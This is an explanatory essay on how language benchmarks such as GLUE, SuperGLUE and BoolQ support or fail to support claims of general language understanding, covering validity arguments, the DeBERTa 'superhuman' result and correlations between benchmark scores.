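# Describing what a language benchmark tests, so that its scores are not read as general language understanding

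## What a benchmark score is evidence for

A language benchmark is a standard test that a research community uses to compare computer systems that work with text. It consists of one or more datasets of questions and a rule for scoring the answers. The practice grew out of a funding problem. Early AI researchers promised machine translation and object recognition within a few years and did not deliver, and DARPA, the US defence research agency that paid for much of the work, could not easily tell whether anyone was making progress. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, recount how DARPA settled in the late 1980s on a more modest arrangement with concrete problems, public data for building systems, and scores on data the systems had not seen.

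Benchmarks were first used in place of broad claims about systems, but their scores are now used to support such claims. A system answers a few thousand questions of one kind, and its makers or the press report that it understands language. Some benchmarks even have this broader interpretation in their names, such as GLUE, the General Language Understanding Evaluation. Whether a score supports that interpretation depends on the steps connecting the questions to the claim, and describing those steps requires a few terms.

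An item in a benchmark is a question together with the answer that the developers have stored as correct. For example, an item might ask whether *Ed ate a burrito* entails *Ed ate a sandwich*, meaning that if the first sentence is true, the second must be too. Bowman and Dahl (2021), who give this example in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, expect most speakers of US English to answer no, but add that pedants and regulatory officials have argued for yes. The task is what the system has to do, which here is to decide whether the first of two sentences entails the second. Researchers call this task natural language inference. The metric is the rule that turns a system's answers into a score. The simplest metric is accuracy, the share of items on which the system's answer matches the stored one.

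A task and a benchmark are easy to confuse because people often call both by the same name. One task could have many different benchmarks, which might vary in their sentences, writers or metric. Bowman and Dahl point out that nobody has a general method of proving that a particular benchmark measures its task. Researchers can only bring a benchmark and its task closer together.

Test developers want to measure a construct, which is an ability they cannot observe directly. For the burrito item, the construct might be knowledge of food words, skill at drawing conclusions from short sentences, or understanding of English. The item and its score are compatible with all three, so they cannot show which one the test measures. Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence for a claim about the construct. It depends on both the score and the claim. For example, a score of 90% on a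 set of food sentences may be good evidence that a system knows food words but poor evidence that it understands English.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. They use "phenomenon" to mean what psychologists call a construct. Their example is GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer short word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. About 78% of the articles defined their phenomenon, though nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered any evidence of construct validity, so readers of the rest had to assume that the score reflected the ability.

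### The validity argument

Educational testers have faced this difficulty for much longer. For example, an examiner must decide from a student's answers to forty questions whether to admit the student to a course. Michael Kane, a specialist in educational measurement, proposed that testers treat such a use of scores as an argument by writing down each step from the answers to the decision, stating what each step assumes, and collecting evidence for the assumptions. The result is called a validity argument, and its steps are called inferences. An inference here is a conclusion that researchers, developers or users draw from scores, rather than a model's production of an output, as in machine learning.

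Kane's own version had four inferences, which the practical guide *A contemporary approach to validity arguments* lists as scoring, generalization, extrapolation and implications. Carol Chapelle and colleagues used a longer chain in their validity argument for the TOEFL, a test of English for university entry. Sugawara and Tsugita (2023), in *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding*, applied a six-inference form of that chain to language-understanding systems. The exact number matters little, since other testers divide the same chain into seven or eight inferences.

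The first inference in the chain, called domain definition, is that the items call on knowledge and skills that matter in the target domain. The target domain is the full set of conditions the score is meant to cover. Supporting this inference requires an analysis of those conditions and a review of the items against them, preferably by people who know the field.

Evaluation is the step from answers to scores. It requires evidence that the metric tracks the target abilities and that the items separate stronger systems from weaker ones. If every system answers the burrito item correctly, the item doesn't help compare them, even if it is sound.

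Generalization leads from the score on these items to the score that the system would get on others of the same kind. It needs a documented collection procedure, reliable stored answers and a statistical estimate of how far the score might move on a fresh sample. Freiesleben and Zezulka give the statistical core. For a system f and n items, the observed error is

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where xᵢ is an item, yᵢ its stored answer, and ℓ, in the simplest case, is 0 when the system's answer matches and 1 when it does not. The quantity of interest is the expected error, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], the average over the whole population of items from which the developers drew their sample. The observed error is a good estimate of the expected one if the system is independent of the test items (its builders did not train it on them, for instance), if the items are independent draws from one population,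 and if there are enough of them. Weaker conditions sometimes suffice. Of the benchmark articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Explanation connects the expected score with the construct. It requires evidence that systems succeed by using the target ability and that no shortcut is available. One check for the entailment task is to hide the first sentence. A system that still answers correctly when it sees only *Ed ate a sandwich* cannot be comparing two sentences.

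Extrapolating from a test to related tasks and datasets requires scores on those other datasets that agree with the test scores. How closely they must agree depends on the claim. For example, researchers in image recognition rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by closely following the original procedure. Systems did about 11% to 14% worse on the new photographs, but their ranking stayed intact. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet scores are much better evidence for how two systems rank at classifying images than for how often either will be right.

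Finally, utilization is the step from the score to some use of it. It requires evidence about the system in practical conditions: what it costs to run, how fast it answers, whether it reproduces harmful stereotypes, and how well it handles deliberately misleading input.

A broader claim has more conditions to meet, and each condition needs its own support. A researcher who reports only that one system beats another on items of this kind can rely mainly on the evaluation and generalization inferences. Claiming that a system understands English requires every inference in the chain, each in a demanding form.

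### Defining the domain

The word "domain" has two meanings here. In language processing it usually means a genre or source of text, as when Bowman and Dahl describe a reading-comprehension benchmark that takes its passages from "the English personal narrative domain". In the validity argument, as Sugawara and Tsugita explain in an appendix, a domain includes any condition that specifies the target behaviour and the experimental setting, such as the genre, the form of the answer and the skills that an item requires. A developer who takes "describe the domain" in the narrow sense will write only "Wikipedia articles". It is safer to call the texts and their origin the "data source" and to keep "target domain" for the full set of conditions.

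Sugawara and Tsugita turn their six inferences into a checklist of 16 questions for people who build or use tests. Three of the questions are about domain definition: whether the test set describes its target tasks and domains in detail, whether its items are labelled with the skills they require, and whether experts have reviewed the items. A good answer to the first question gives the information below. The right-hand column fills it in for an imaginary test that contains the burrito item.

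| What the description states | Imaginary test with the burrito item |
|---|---|
| General goal | To find out whether a system can tell which everyday conclusions follow from a short statement |
| Test format | Two English sentences as input, "yes" or "no" as output |
| Intended task | Decide whether the first sentence entails the second |
| Data source | Sentences about meals by paid online writers in the United States, 2026 |
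| Potential application | Checking that automatic summaries of restaurant reviews add nothing that the reviews do not support |
| Target knowledge and skills | Knowing which food words name kinds of which others; handling negation and quantity words |

For the last row, developers can write their own taxonomy (a defined list of categories of knowledge or skill) or use an existing one. This row is probably the hardest to fill. Bowman and Dahl doubt that suitable taxonomies will be available for most tasks of interest, or that the available ones will be thorough enough to turn directly into datasets.

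Sugawara and Tsugita argue that no test defines language understanding. Passing one gives observers inductive evidence, which may make them confident enough to say that a system understands language *under condition c*. The condition covers skills, tasks, data sources, input and output format, and potential applications, which is nearly the same list as in the table. On this view, the claim that a system understands language is incomplete without a condition, which the test description supplies.

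Sugawara and Tsugita let test developers choose which behaviour counts as understanding, because people with different purposes will choose differently and no test can settle the choice for them. They ask developers to state their choice, so that a reader with another purpose can see that the result does not carry over. It seems right to put that burden on developers, though they remain free to choose a convenient definition and declare success, and a clearly described test may still measure something trivial.

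Testers of human language ability do much of this work before they write any items. *Expanding Kane's argument-based validity framework* (Dai, Vu and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual evidence as an analysis of the situations in which people will need the language, and interviews or surveys with insiders. Before hiring writers for the imaginary test, somebody would read real restaurant reviews and their summaries, and talk to the people who now check them. Evidence for extrapolation can come only once the test is running and there are results to compare with behaviour outside it.

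### Why later steps cannot repair the first

In the earlier *Threats to the Valid Use of Assessments*, Crooks, Kane and Cohen (1996) describe assessment as a chain of eight links. They argue that the weakest link limits the validity of the whole, and that strengthening the others gains nothing until that one is stronger. They also warn that testers are tempted to work on the links they can study with numbers. Domain definition is not a separate link in their chain, but their distinction between the target domain and the assessed domain shows what goes wrong when testers neglect it. The target domain contains all the tasks relevant to the intended interpretation. The assessed domain is the collection of tasks from which the test could pass for a random sample. It is usually only part of the target domain, and often a systematically biased part.

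Suppose the developers of the imaginary test claim that it measures everyday reasoning in general, but only 60% of everyday reasoning resembles their meal sentences. The other 40% depends on time and cause, for which they have no items. If a system scores 90% on the test, its score over all everyday reasoning is 0.6 × 90 plus 0.4 times an unknown number between 0 and 100, so it lies between 54% and 94%. Ten times as many meal sentences would make the 90% estimate more precise, but the range would be just as wide. A larger sample brings the observed error closer to the expected error in the population sampled, which here is meal sentences rather than everyday reasoning as a whole.

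Better scoring does not help either, because the stored answers depend on the target domain. If the developers ask ten American diners whether a burrito is a sandwich, all ten may say no, and the item will look flawless. But if the intended use is to apply a regulation that counts a burrito as a sandwich, the item penalizes every system that answers correctly under that regulation. Work on the explanation inference could establish that systems solve the items through real knowledge of everyday food words. That finding would be sound, but it would concern a different construct from the one the regulator asked about.

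Extrapolation is a partial exception. When systems that do well on the test do badly on related datasets, the developers learn that something is wrong. But they need to know which datasets are related, and Freiesleben and Zezulka note that this depends on the scope of the claim. Without a stated target domain, a defender of the test can always call a dataset with bad results a different task. Developers who accept the results can either write items for the missing part of the domain or narrow the claim to fit the items they have, and both require defining the domain again. Freiesleben and Zezulka build this step into their procedure, which ends by constraining the inference in light of the evidence and then validating the narrower version from the start. Crooks and colleagues would have planners avoid this repetition by working through the chain in reverse, settling the test's purpose and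 the decisions that will rest on it before they design any tasks.

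## How a narrow result comes to be read as general understanding

By contrast, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) built *GLUE* from nine existing datasets, reasoning that other researchers had already implicitly agreed that these were challenging and interesting. Most language systems of the time could do one task and struggled with text unlike their training data. GLUE was meant to encourage systems that reuse what they learn on one task when they do another.

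| Dataset | What the system has to decide | Source of the text |
|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Whether a string of words is a grammatical sentence | Books and articles on linguistic theory |
| SST-2 | Whether a sentence is positive or negative | Film reviews |
| MRPC | Whether two sentences mean the same | Online news |
| QQP | Whether two questions mean the same | The question-and-answer site Quora |
| STS-B | How similar two sentences are, from 1 to 5 | Headlines, captions and entailment datasets |
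| MNLI | Whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither | Ten sources, including speech, fiction and government reports |
| QNLI | Whether a sentence contains the answer to a question | Wikipedia |
| RTE | Whether one sentence entails another | News and Wikipedia |
| WNLI | Whether a sentence entails a version of itself with a noun in place of the pronoun | Fiction |

In each row the system reads one or two sentences and returns a label or a number. It never reads a whole page, writes a paragraph or holds a conversation. Some of the datasets have few training examples, so a system needs knowledge from elsewhere to do well on them. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, criticize GLUE at length, but they accept that a set of tasks like this can in principle test whether knowledge of a language carries over from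 one task to another. The name "General Language Understanding" describes a much broader ability than carrying knowledge between tasks of this kind.

By July 2019, about a year after GLUE appeared, the best system had 88.4 points, while the estimate for people was 87.1. The team responded with a harder benchmark, SuperGLUE. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) report in *SuperGLUE* that they published a call for tasks and received about 30 proposals. (Raji and colleagues mistakenly tell this story about GLUE.) They rejected many proposals because the licences were restrictive, the formats were complicated or systems had little room left to improve. They then tried the remaining tasks on people and on BERT, a language model that Google had released in 2018, and dropped any that were too hard for people without long training or too easy for BERT. Eight tasks remained: four in question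 answering, two in entailment, one about word senses and one about what a pronoun refers to.

The team also excluded texts that require specialist knowledge, such as medical notes. It left out some writing tasks too, because automatic metrics judge written answers badly. These rules are sensible for a competition. Another rule required every task to test whether a system can understand and reason about English texts, but a rule about each task separately cannot ensure that the eight tasks together cover what people do with a language.

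### Eight tasks, one number

The SuperGLUE score is the plain average of eight task scores. Where a task has two metrics, the developers average those first. In the SuperGLUE paper, Wang and colleagues explain that they weighted the tasks equally because they had no fair criterion for weighting them differently. But the tasks differ greatly in size, so an item in a small task affects the total much more than an item in a large one. The pronoun task has 146 test items and the largest reading task, which uses news articles, has 10,000, so one pronoun item moves the total about as much as 68 news items.

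On 6 January 2021, Microsoft's new language model, DeBERTa, was above the human score on the SuperGLUE leaderboard. The margin was small, as Microsoft reported 89.9 points for the single model and 89.8 for people. Two more errors on the pronoun task would have lowered the model's score by 2/146 × 100/8, or about 0.17 points, which is more than its reported lead. A combination of several DeBERTa models scored 90.3.

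The human score of 89.8 is also an average of widely different task scores. People scored 80 on the word-sense task and about 67 on MultiRC, a reading task in which they mark each of several candidate answers as true or false. They averaged about 95 on the other six tasks, including 100 on two of them. The word-sense task and MultiRC therefore account for much of the gap between the human score and 100, and both have problems that have little to do with how well people read.

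Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, examined the stored answers. In one MultiRC item, "Mass of the object" counts as true and "The object's mass" as false, so a careful reader will get one of them wrong. For the word-sense task, they asked 25 people at a Danish conference to label six items. One item asks whether "line" has the same sense in a sentence about a dead phone line and in the phrase "a dedicated line". The stored answer is yes, but 14 of the 25 chose no. The majority contradicted the stored answer on three of the six items. Six items are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they suggest that people could not have earned some of the 20 points they lost on this task. The systems also lose points on these tasks, and people still lead on word senses, so dropping both tasks would not settle whether people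 or systems are ahead.

Pay for the human participants varied too. The SuperGLUE team paid $23.75 an hour for the tasks it tested itself, while the news task's developers had paid $3.60. On most tasks, people answered only a sample of the items given to the systems, such as 100 of the 3,245 yes/no questions. Human accuracy on those 100 was 89%, which by the usual formula has a margin of error of about 6 points either way. The best system that Declerck and colleagues list scored 3.4 points higher, which is within that margin.

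Systems may also benefit from patterns that people never have the chance to learn. In one of the entailment datasets, the recorded answer is usually "true" when the second text repeats part of the first word for word, and "false" when that part appears with a negation. A system can learn this from training examples. A person who reads "I don't think they should abolish it" may well reason that the speaker's opinion doesn't establish whether they should, and be marked wrong.

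An earlier study of GLUE, which Declerck and colleagues discuss, gives some idea of how large such effects are. When the study kept only the items on which all five annotators agreed, the comparison shifted in people's favour by more than 3 points on average. Declerck and colleagues conclude that there is no real evidence for superhuman language ability in the systems they examined, but that they cannot claim the opposite either, since nobody had compared people and systems under fair conditions.

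### From the score to the headline

Microsoft put the benchmark's name in the title of its announcement. Near the end of the post, it calls the result "an important milestone toward general AI", but adds in the next sentence that the model is "by no means" at the human level of language understanding, because people can use what they know from old tasks to solve a new one with little or no demonstration.

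The technology site Neowin ran the story under the headline *Microsoft's AI model has outperformed humans in natural language understanding*. The headline replaces the benchmark's name with the ability it was supposed to measure, although the article quotes Microsoft's qualification in full. VentureBeat was more careful and told its readers that SuperGLUE is neither a perfect nor a complete test of human language ability. Critics can drop the qualification too. Raji and colleagues quote the sentence about general AI as an example of distortion in marketing, but leave out the qualification that follows it.

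No one involved needed to say anything false about the numbers. The developers gave a collection of tasks an ambitious name, averaged the results because they had no better way to combine them, and published a human score for comparison. A headline writer then shortened the description of the result. The name made this easy because "General Language Understanding Evaluation" already contains the phrase "general language understanding".

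### Whether any dataset could stand for general ability

Raji and colleagues take their title from a Sesame Street picture book in which Grover visits a museum said to hold everything in the whole wide world. After visiting rooms for carrots and for tall things, he opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outdoors. They argue that no dataset can represent a general ability, and that adding more tasks would not change this.

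Raji and colleagues have strong evidence about the choice of tasks. One would expect developers of a test of general understanding to start from some theory of it, but in their own account the GLUE and SuperGLUE developers mention licences and headroom (room for models to improve) instead. Raji and colleagues also point to missing skills, such as pragmatics (what speakers convey beyond the literal words) and handling negation properly. GLUE has a diagnostic set that covers negation, but it does not count towards the score. This evidence shows that the two collections are poor samples of language understanding, but it does not settle whether somebody could assemble a good one.

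A finite test could still measure a general ability. Pollsters learn about millions of voters by asking a thousand, and a test score can estimate the expected error in a population of any size. The more convincing objection is that the sample has to come from a population somebody can describe. Raji and colleagues distinguish knowledge of a language, which is fairly self-contained, from knowledge of the world, which is open-ended. Understanding what people say takes both. Nobody has a list of everything people might talk about, or knows how often each topic should occur on a test, so nobody can draw a random sample from "language understanding" as they could from the yes/no questions people typed into Google in a given year. This objection seems right, but a narrow test might still predict performance far beyond what it samples, as it could if scores on different tests rise together.

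Every dataset also comes from particular people and places. In the 2011 version of ImageNet, 45% of the pictures came from the United States and about 1% each from China and India. GLUE and SuperGLUE contain only English. Raji and colleagues object that developers who call a benchmark general can avoid reporting such limits. That complaint about documentation is fair, but researchers have to test how much a narrow source distorts a score. Sugawara and Tsugita describe one such test on SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia articles. Miller and colleagues collected similar questions about newspaper articles and product reviews, and a broad range of systems did much worse on the new questions on average.

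Raji and colleagues also blame how people use general benchmarks. Researchers chase small gains on a leaderboard, and companies put the scores in their advertising. Baidu, the Chinese search company, cheated on ImageNet to support claims about its products. Such misuse is a reason for developers to choose modest names, but it is not evidence that a dataset cannot measure general ability, because people could misuse a perfect test in the same way. Raji and colleagues would limit benchmarks to concrete tasks with a stated context and study broader abilities by other means, such as systematic test suites and error analysis.

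### The octopus on the cable

A year earlier, Emily Bender, who co-wrote that critique, had made a more radical argument with Alexander Koller. *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) argues that a system that learns from text alone does not understand language, whatever it scores. The paper defines meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, where E is the set of possible expressions and I is the set of communicative intents, or what speakers want to get across. Understanding an expression is getting from it to the right intent, and a system that has only seen members of E has no pairs of expressions and intents to learn from.

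Bender and Koller imagine two people, A and B, who are stranded alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows nothing about life on land, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and after a while it can predict how B would reply. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It manages small talk, but Bender and Koller expect it to fail when A asks how to build a coconut catapult or what to do about an approaching bear, because it has no idea what coconuts or bears are and has seen no similar conversation to copy.

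The story combines a definition with a prediction, which need separate treatment. Samuel Bowman, who worked on both GLUE and SuperGLUE, accepts the definitional argument under some mainstream definitions of "meaning", but he points out in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) that it implies little about behaviour. If a translation system built a rich internal model of the world from text and used it for every sentence, it would still work without meaning by this definition, even if its translations were excellent. The argument also does not apply directly to systems that learn partly from images or human labels.

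Other definitions of meaning lead to different answers. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the philosopher Gottlob Frege's distinction between a word's reference, the thing it stands for, and its sense, the way it presents that thing. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus but differ in sense. If meaning requires reference, the octopus has none, but if sense counts too, one can argue that a language model's internal representations carry some meaning.

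Bender and Koller's prediction has held up less well than their definition. Sahlgren and Carlsson, in *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021), agree that a language model cannot by itself act on an instruction in the world, but see no reason in principle why it could not master language as a human user does. A model trained on web text may have seen plenty of advice about bears. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that current models work out many things that a speaker only implies, for instance that a colleague praised only for being on time is probably not held in high regard. Other evidence indicates that text contains more information about the world than Bender and Koller's story suggests. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes how researchers can retrieve visual concepts from text alone by mapping the numerical representations of words in language models onto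 those of pictures in vision models. A defender of Bender and Koller can reply that matching structure is still not reference, but this supports only their definition, not their prediction about A's suspicions.

Sugawara and Tsugita object to Bender and Koller's octopus test mainly because failing it would not show a lack of understanding. Somebody who understands English perfectly well may not know how to build a catapult. In the Loebner competition, an annual contest based on Turing's imitation game, judges mistook a human for a machine because the person wrote long, well-informed paragraphs. Success is just as hard to interpret, since the person talking to the octopus may ask easy questions. Understanding also takes many forms, so one conversation cannot represent all of them.

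### Understanding under a condition

Their alternative starts from a view of intelligence that the philosopher Diane Proudfoot finds in Turing. On this view, intelligence resembles colour: a thing is red if it looks red to normal people in normal conditions. Sugawara and Tsugita apply the idea to language but replace the open-ended conversation with a specific test. Write H for the hypothesis that x understands language under the condition c, and e for x's performance on a test under c. Then x understands language under c if and only if

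P(H | e) > t

where P is the probability that an average observer gives to the hypothesis after seeing the evidence, and t is a threshold. In practice the observers are the people with a stake in the result, or experts who represent them.

The formula makes more sense as a rule about when people are entitled to claim that a system understands language than as a definition of understanding. If it were a definition, a system could stop understanding language without changing at all, because observers would lower their probability once somebody discovered that the test has a shortcut. Sugawara and Tsugita read the formula in much the same way, as an account of how we know that a system understands, which avoids any commitment to what understanding is.

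The rest depends on c, and an example shows why c needs each of its parts. One question in BoolQ, a SuperGLUE task, is whether Barq's root beer is a Pepsi product. According to the accompanying passage, the Barq family owns the brand and the Coca-Cola Company bottles it, and the stored answer is no.

- **Task.** The system answers from a passage that contains the answer. Without this detail, a reader might suppose that it finds the passage itself or answers from memory.
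- **Data source.** The questions come from anonymous users of Google's search engine and the passages from the English Wikipedia. The score is weaker evidence about, say, tenants' questions on their leases.
- **Format.** The output is yes or no. A program that always gives the more common answer scores 62%, so a score of 90% is less far from guesswork than it looks.
- **Skills.** This item requires telling an owner from a bottler and knowing that Coca-Cola is not Pepsi. Other items require other things, and a total score does not distinguish them.
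- **Application.** The use determines how many errors are acceptable. Raji and colleagues quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who observes that 80% accuracy may be enough for classifying irises, but that anyone sorting mushrooms for dinner would want 99% or more.

The SuperGLUE average has no comparable description. Each of its eight tasks has its own conditions, and roughly all they share is that the text is in English and a program can mark the answers. A claim about understanding under those shared conditions would describe the score accurately, but few people would want to make it.

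### Claiming too little

Researchers can also cite a system's failure without its conditions, and so understate what current systems can do. Bowman calls this underclaiming. In 2017, Jia and Liang added distracting sentences to the passages in SQuAD, and the best system they studied fell from 81 points to 39. By 2019 a newer system scored 69 on the same harder version, but later papers still cited the 2017 result as a fact about "current deep learning systems". Bowman also took a random sample of ten papers on analysing language models from a 2021 conference. None studied a model released after summer 2019, and five studied only BERT. BERT did slightly worse than chance on SuperGLUE's pronoun task, while the newer DeBERTa reached 96%.

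Some tests exaggerate failure by design. To build an adversarial test set, developers ask people to write items and keep those that a particular model gets wrong. Any model that ever makes a mistake will score zero on a test of its own mistakes. Likewise, a careful annotator sometimes disagrees with the majority and would score zero on a test made up of those disagreements. The low score results from how the developers chose the items and is almost no evidence of how well the model or the annotator reads.

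Bowman's worry is partly practical. A company that sees a system working well for its own purposes will stop listening to people who insist that the system understands nothing, even when they correctly warn that it is biased. This undermines any hope critics may have that stressing the system's limits will discourage companies from using it where it does harm. He proposes that anyone who reports a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick that model or a similar one.

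These requirements fit Sugawara and Tsugita's formulation fairly well. That a test is deliberately tricky is a fact about the data source, so it belongs in c. The model's identity belongs in x, which is easy to forget when writing about "language models" in general. With both specified, the 2017 result is that a system of that year scored 39 on SQuAD passages with sentences added to mislead it. That remains true when better systems appear, and it can't be mistaken for a limit on what machines can do. Similarly, the DeBERTa result is that the model averaged 89.9 on eight English tasks, where paid annotators, who mostly answered a sample of the items, averaged 89.8.

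## What it shows that scores on different tests rise together

Different tests of capability largely give similar results, which makes the conditions of any one test matter less. *Benchmark correlations*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compares how popular benchmarks rank language models. It uses the rank correlation, which is 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated, and −1 when they are reversed. The median across pairs of benchmarks is 0.73. It is 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as two maths benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories, so benchmarks from different categories agree almost as much as those from the same category.

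Models in 2026 are also competent at a very wide range of work. According to Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), they can make a reasonable attempt at almost any coding task, and an AI agent runs a real café. Models have also become better at puzzles from an undisclosed game that their developers probably never trained them on.

These facts make a good case for treating benchmark scores as measures of general language understanding. Nobody can list everything that people might talk about, but a benchmark doesn't need such a list if a single ability lies behind most of it. A few thousand questions of almost any kind would then show how much of that ability a model has.

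### One ability and many errors

The simplest statistical version of this idea is the one-factor model, which goes back to Charles Spearman's work on human intelligence in 1904. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, gives the general form, which for a single ability becomes

x = λf + e

where x is a model's score on one test, f is its ability, λ is the loading (how strongly the test depends on the ability), and e is the error. Scores and abilities are in standard deviations above or below the average model. "Error" is a slightly misleading name, because e covers everything that affects this test alone. That includes luck and odd wording, but also any real skill that the other tests don't require.

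If the errors on two tests are unrelated, the correlation between the tests is the product of their loadings. Two tests that each have a loading of 0.95 therefore correlate at about 0.9.

The imaginary test of meal sentences can illustrate how much can be inferred from such a correlation. A system scored 90% on that test, so its score over everyday reasoning as a whole could be anywhere from 54% to 94%. Suppose somebody writes items for the missing 40%, on time and cause, and gives both tests to fifty other models. They average 75 on meals, with a standard deviation of 10, and 55 on time and cause, with a standard deviation of 15, and the correlation between the two scores is 0.9.

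The system's score of 90 is 1.5 standard deviations above the average. With a correlation of 0.9, the best prediction for its score on time and cause is 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35 standard deviations above the average, or about 75 points. This prediction is typically off by √(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 0.44 standard deviations, or 6.5 points, so if the scores are roughly bell-shaped, the actual score should fall between 62 and 88 about 95% of the time. This narrows the range for everyday reasoning as a whole from 54–94% to about 79–89%.

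That is a large gain, but it required someone to write the time-and-cause items. If everyday reasoning has another part that neither test covers, we have no correlation to use for that part, so we can't narrow its range.

A correlation of 0.9 does not guarantee that the two tests will rank any given pair of models the same way. If we pick two models at random, the one that does better on meals will also do better on time and cause in about 86% of cases. If they are only 2 points apart on meals, this falls to about 61%. The correlation also does not measure how high the scores are. If the time-and-cause items were so hard that every model scored 30 points lower on them, the correlation would still be 0.9.

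The correlation also depends on which models are compared. If their abilities were a third as spread out and the errors stayed the same size, the correlation would fall from 0.9 to 0.5. Epoch AI warns of this effect in its own figures. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

Models closer in ability may not keep the same order from one test to another. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) ranks models by how well they hold conversations in European languages and compares that ranking with those from other benchmarks. Kendall's τ, another measure of agreement between rankings, is 0.60 for LMArena, where people vote on answers, 0.40 for the science questions of GPQA Diamond, and 0.00 for BrowseComp, a test of web research. Five models are too few to establish much, but these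 figures are a reminder that a median of 0.73 does not guarantee agreement between a particular pair of tests.

### Whether reasoning and knowledge come apart

If one ability determined scores on every benchmark, a reasoning test would rank models just as a knowledge test does, and the benchmarks' names would mean little. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) examined this in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, using 53 models and 56 benchmarks. Seventeen benchmarks were meant to measure capabilities (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarization), and 39 were meant to measure aspects of safety, such as bias or refusing harmful requests. The team labelled each benchmark with the concept its developers had named, merging similar concepts.

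The main analysis excluded eight benchmarks. On four of them, including BoolQ, the best model scored barely higher than the median model. On the other four, scores depended on whether models followed the output format. In one of these, bAbI, models are instructed to answer in a single word, but 52 items have two-word answers such as "west north", and 47 models got all 52 wrong.

The remaining 48 benchmarks were judged by two standards that psychologists have long applied to tests. Scores on tests of the same concept should correlate (convergent validity), and they should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on tests of different concepts (discriminant validity). The capability benchmarks met the first standard but not the second. Excluding summarization, which was distinct from the other capabilities, the average rank correlation between two benchmarks was the same, to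 within 0.01, whether their capability labels matched or differed.

A second analysis used individual answers from the 37 benchmarks whose items are simply right or wrong. It relied on item response theory, a family of models from educational testing. In the simplest version, the probability that a model answers an item correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability and b is the item's difficulty. For each pair of benchmarks, Desai and colleagues hid a fifth of the answers and predicted them in two ways, once with a single θ per model for both benchmarks and once with a separate θ for each benchmark. If the benchmarks measure different abilities, separate values should predict better. The measure of success was the AUC, the chance that a correct answer receives a higher predicted probability than an incorrect one.

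Modelling separate abilities improved the AUC by only 0.011 for pairs of one reasoning and one knowledge benchmark. The gain was 0.016 for pairs of reasoning benchmarks, so these were, if anything, slightly less alike than the mixed pairs. The method can detect differences where they exist. The gain was 0.062 between tests of refusing harmful requests and tests of wrongly refusing harmless ones, and models that did well on one kind tended to do badly on the other.

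The study provides little evidence about comprehension, the label closest to language understanding. Without BoolQ, only two benchmarks have that label: NarrativeQA, which has questions about stories, and RAFT, a collection of classification tasks such as recognizing hate speech.

The answer format also mattered. For the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, the team estimated how strongly sharing a format and sharing a concept each predict the correlation between two benchmarks. The coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because in this group only refusal tests used a language model to judge free answers. Benchmarks that differed in format therefore often also differed in whether they tested refusing requests or solving problems. One refusal test used multiple choice, and it ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests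 than like the other refusal tests, which suggests that format has some effect of its own. Testing the same questions in several formats would show how large that effect is.

The clearest case of a misleading name is BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model may choose John, but so may a model that reasons badly. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. The average correlation was 0.15 higher (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). Companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias result for a new model, so readers may mistake better reasoning for less bias.

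Desai and colleagues note that they did not remove the general dimension that may drive performance on many benchmarks. If a sample of runners included both toddlers and Olympic athletes, sprints and long races would rank them almost identically, although sprinting and endurance are different abilities. The models in the study also vary widely, from half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to 685 billion. The results were similar when the team analysed older and newer models separately, but the newer half also mixes very small models with very large ones. The study therefore shows that these rankings can't separate reasoning from knowledge, which is a problem for anyone who cites them as evidence of reasoning in particular, but it doesn't show that the two are the same. The team suggests subtracting the general dimension from the scores and comparing what is left.

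### General ability or model size

Kearns compared the scores of 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a difficult benchmark that includes detecting sarcasm, working out dates and keeping track of objects that people swap. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 after he subtracted the score that a model's size predicted for each task.

An ordinary factor model with five factors gave one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. Kearns believes that this factor is mostly a stand-in for size. His alternative, the structured capabilities model, makes size an explicit influence on several capabilities, which in turn influence the scores:

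B′ = L(w log n) + E

Here n is the number of parameters, w is how much each capability grows with size, L contains the loadings, and E contains the errors. B′ contains the scores after a transformation that accounts for guessing and allows performance to follow an S-shaped curve as language models grow. In this statistical model, the dominant factor disappears. The three largest factors account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation, and Kearns links them to simple counting and parsing, to judgements about meaning and cause, and to keeping track of several steps.

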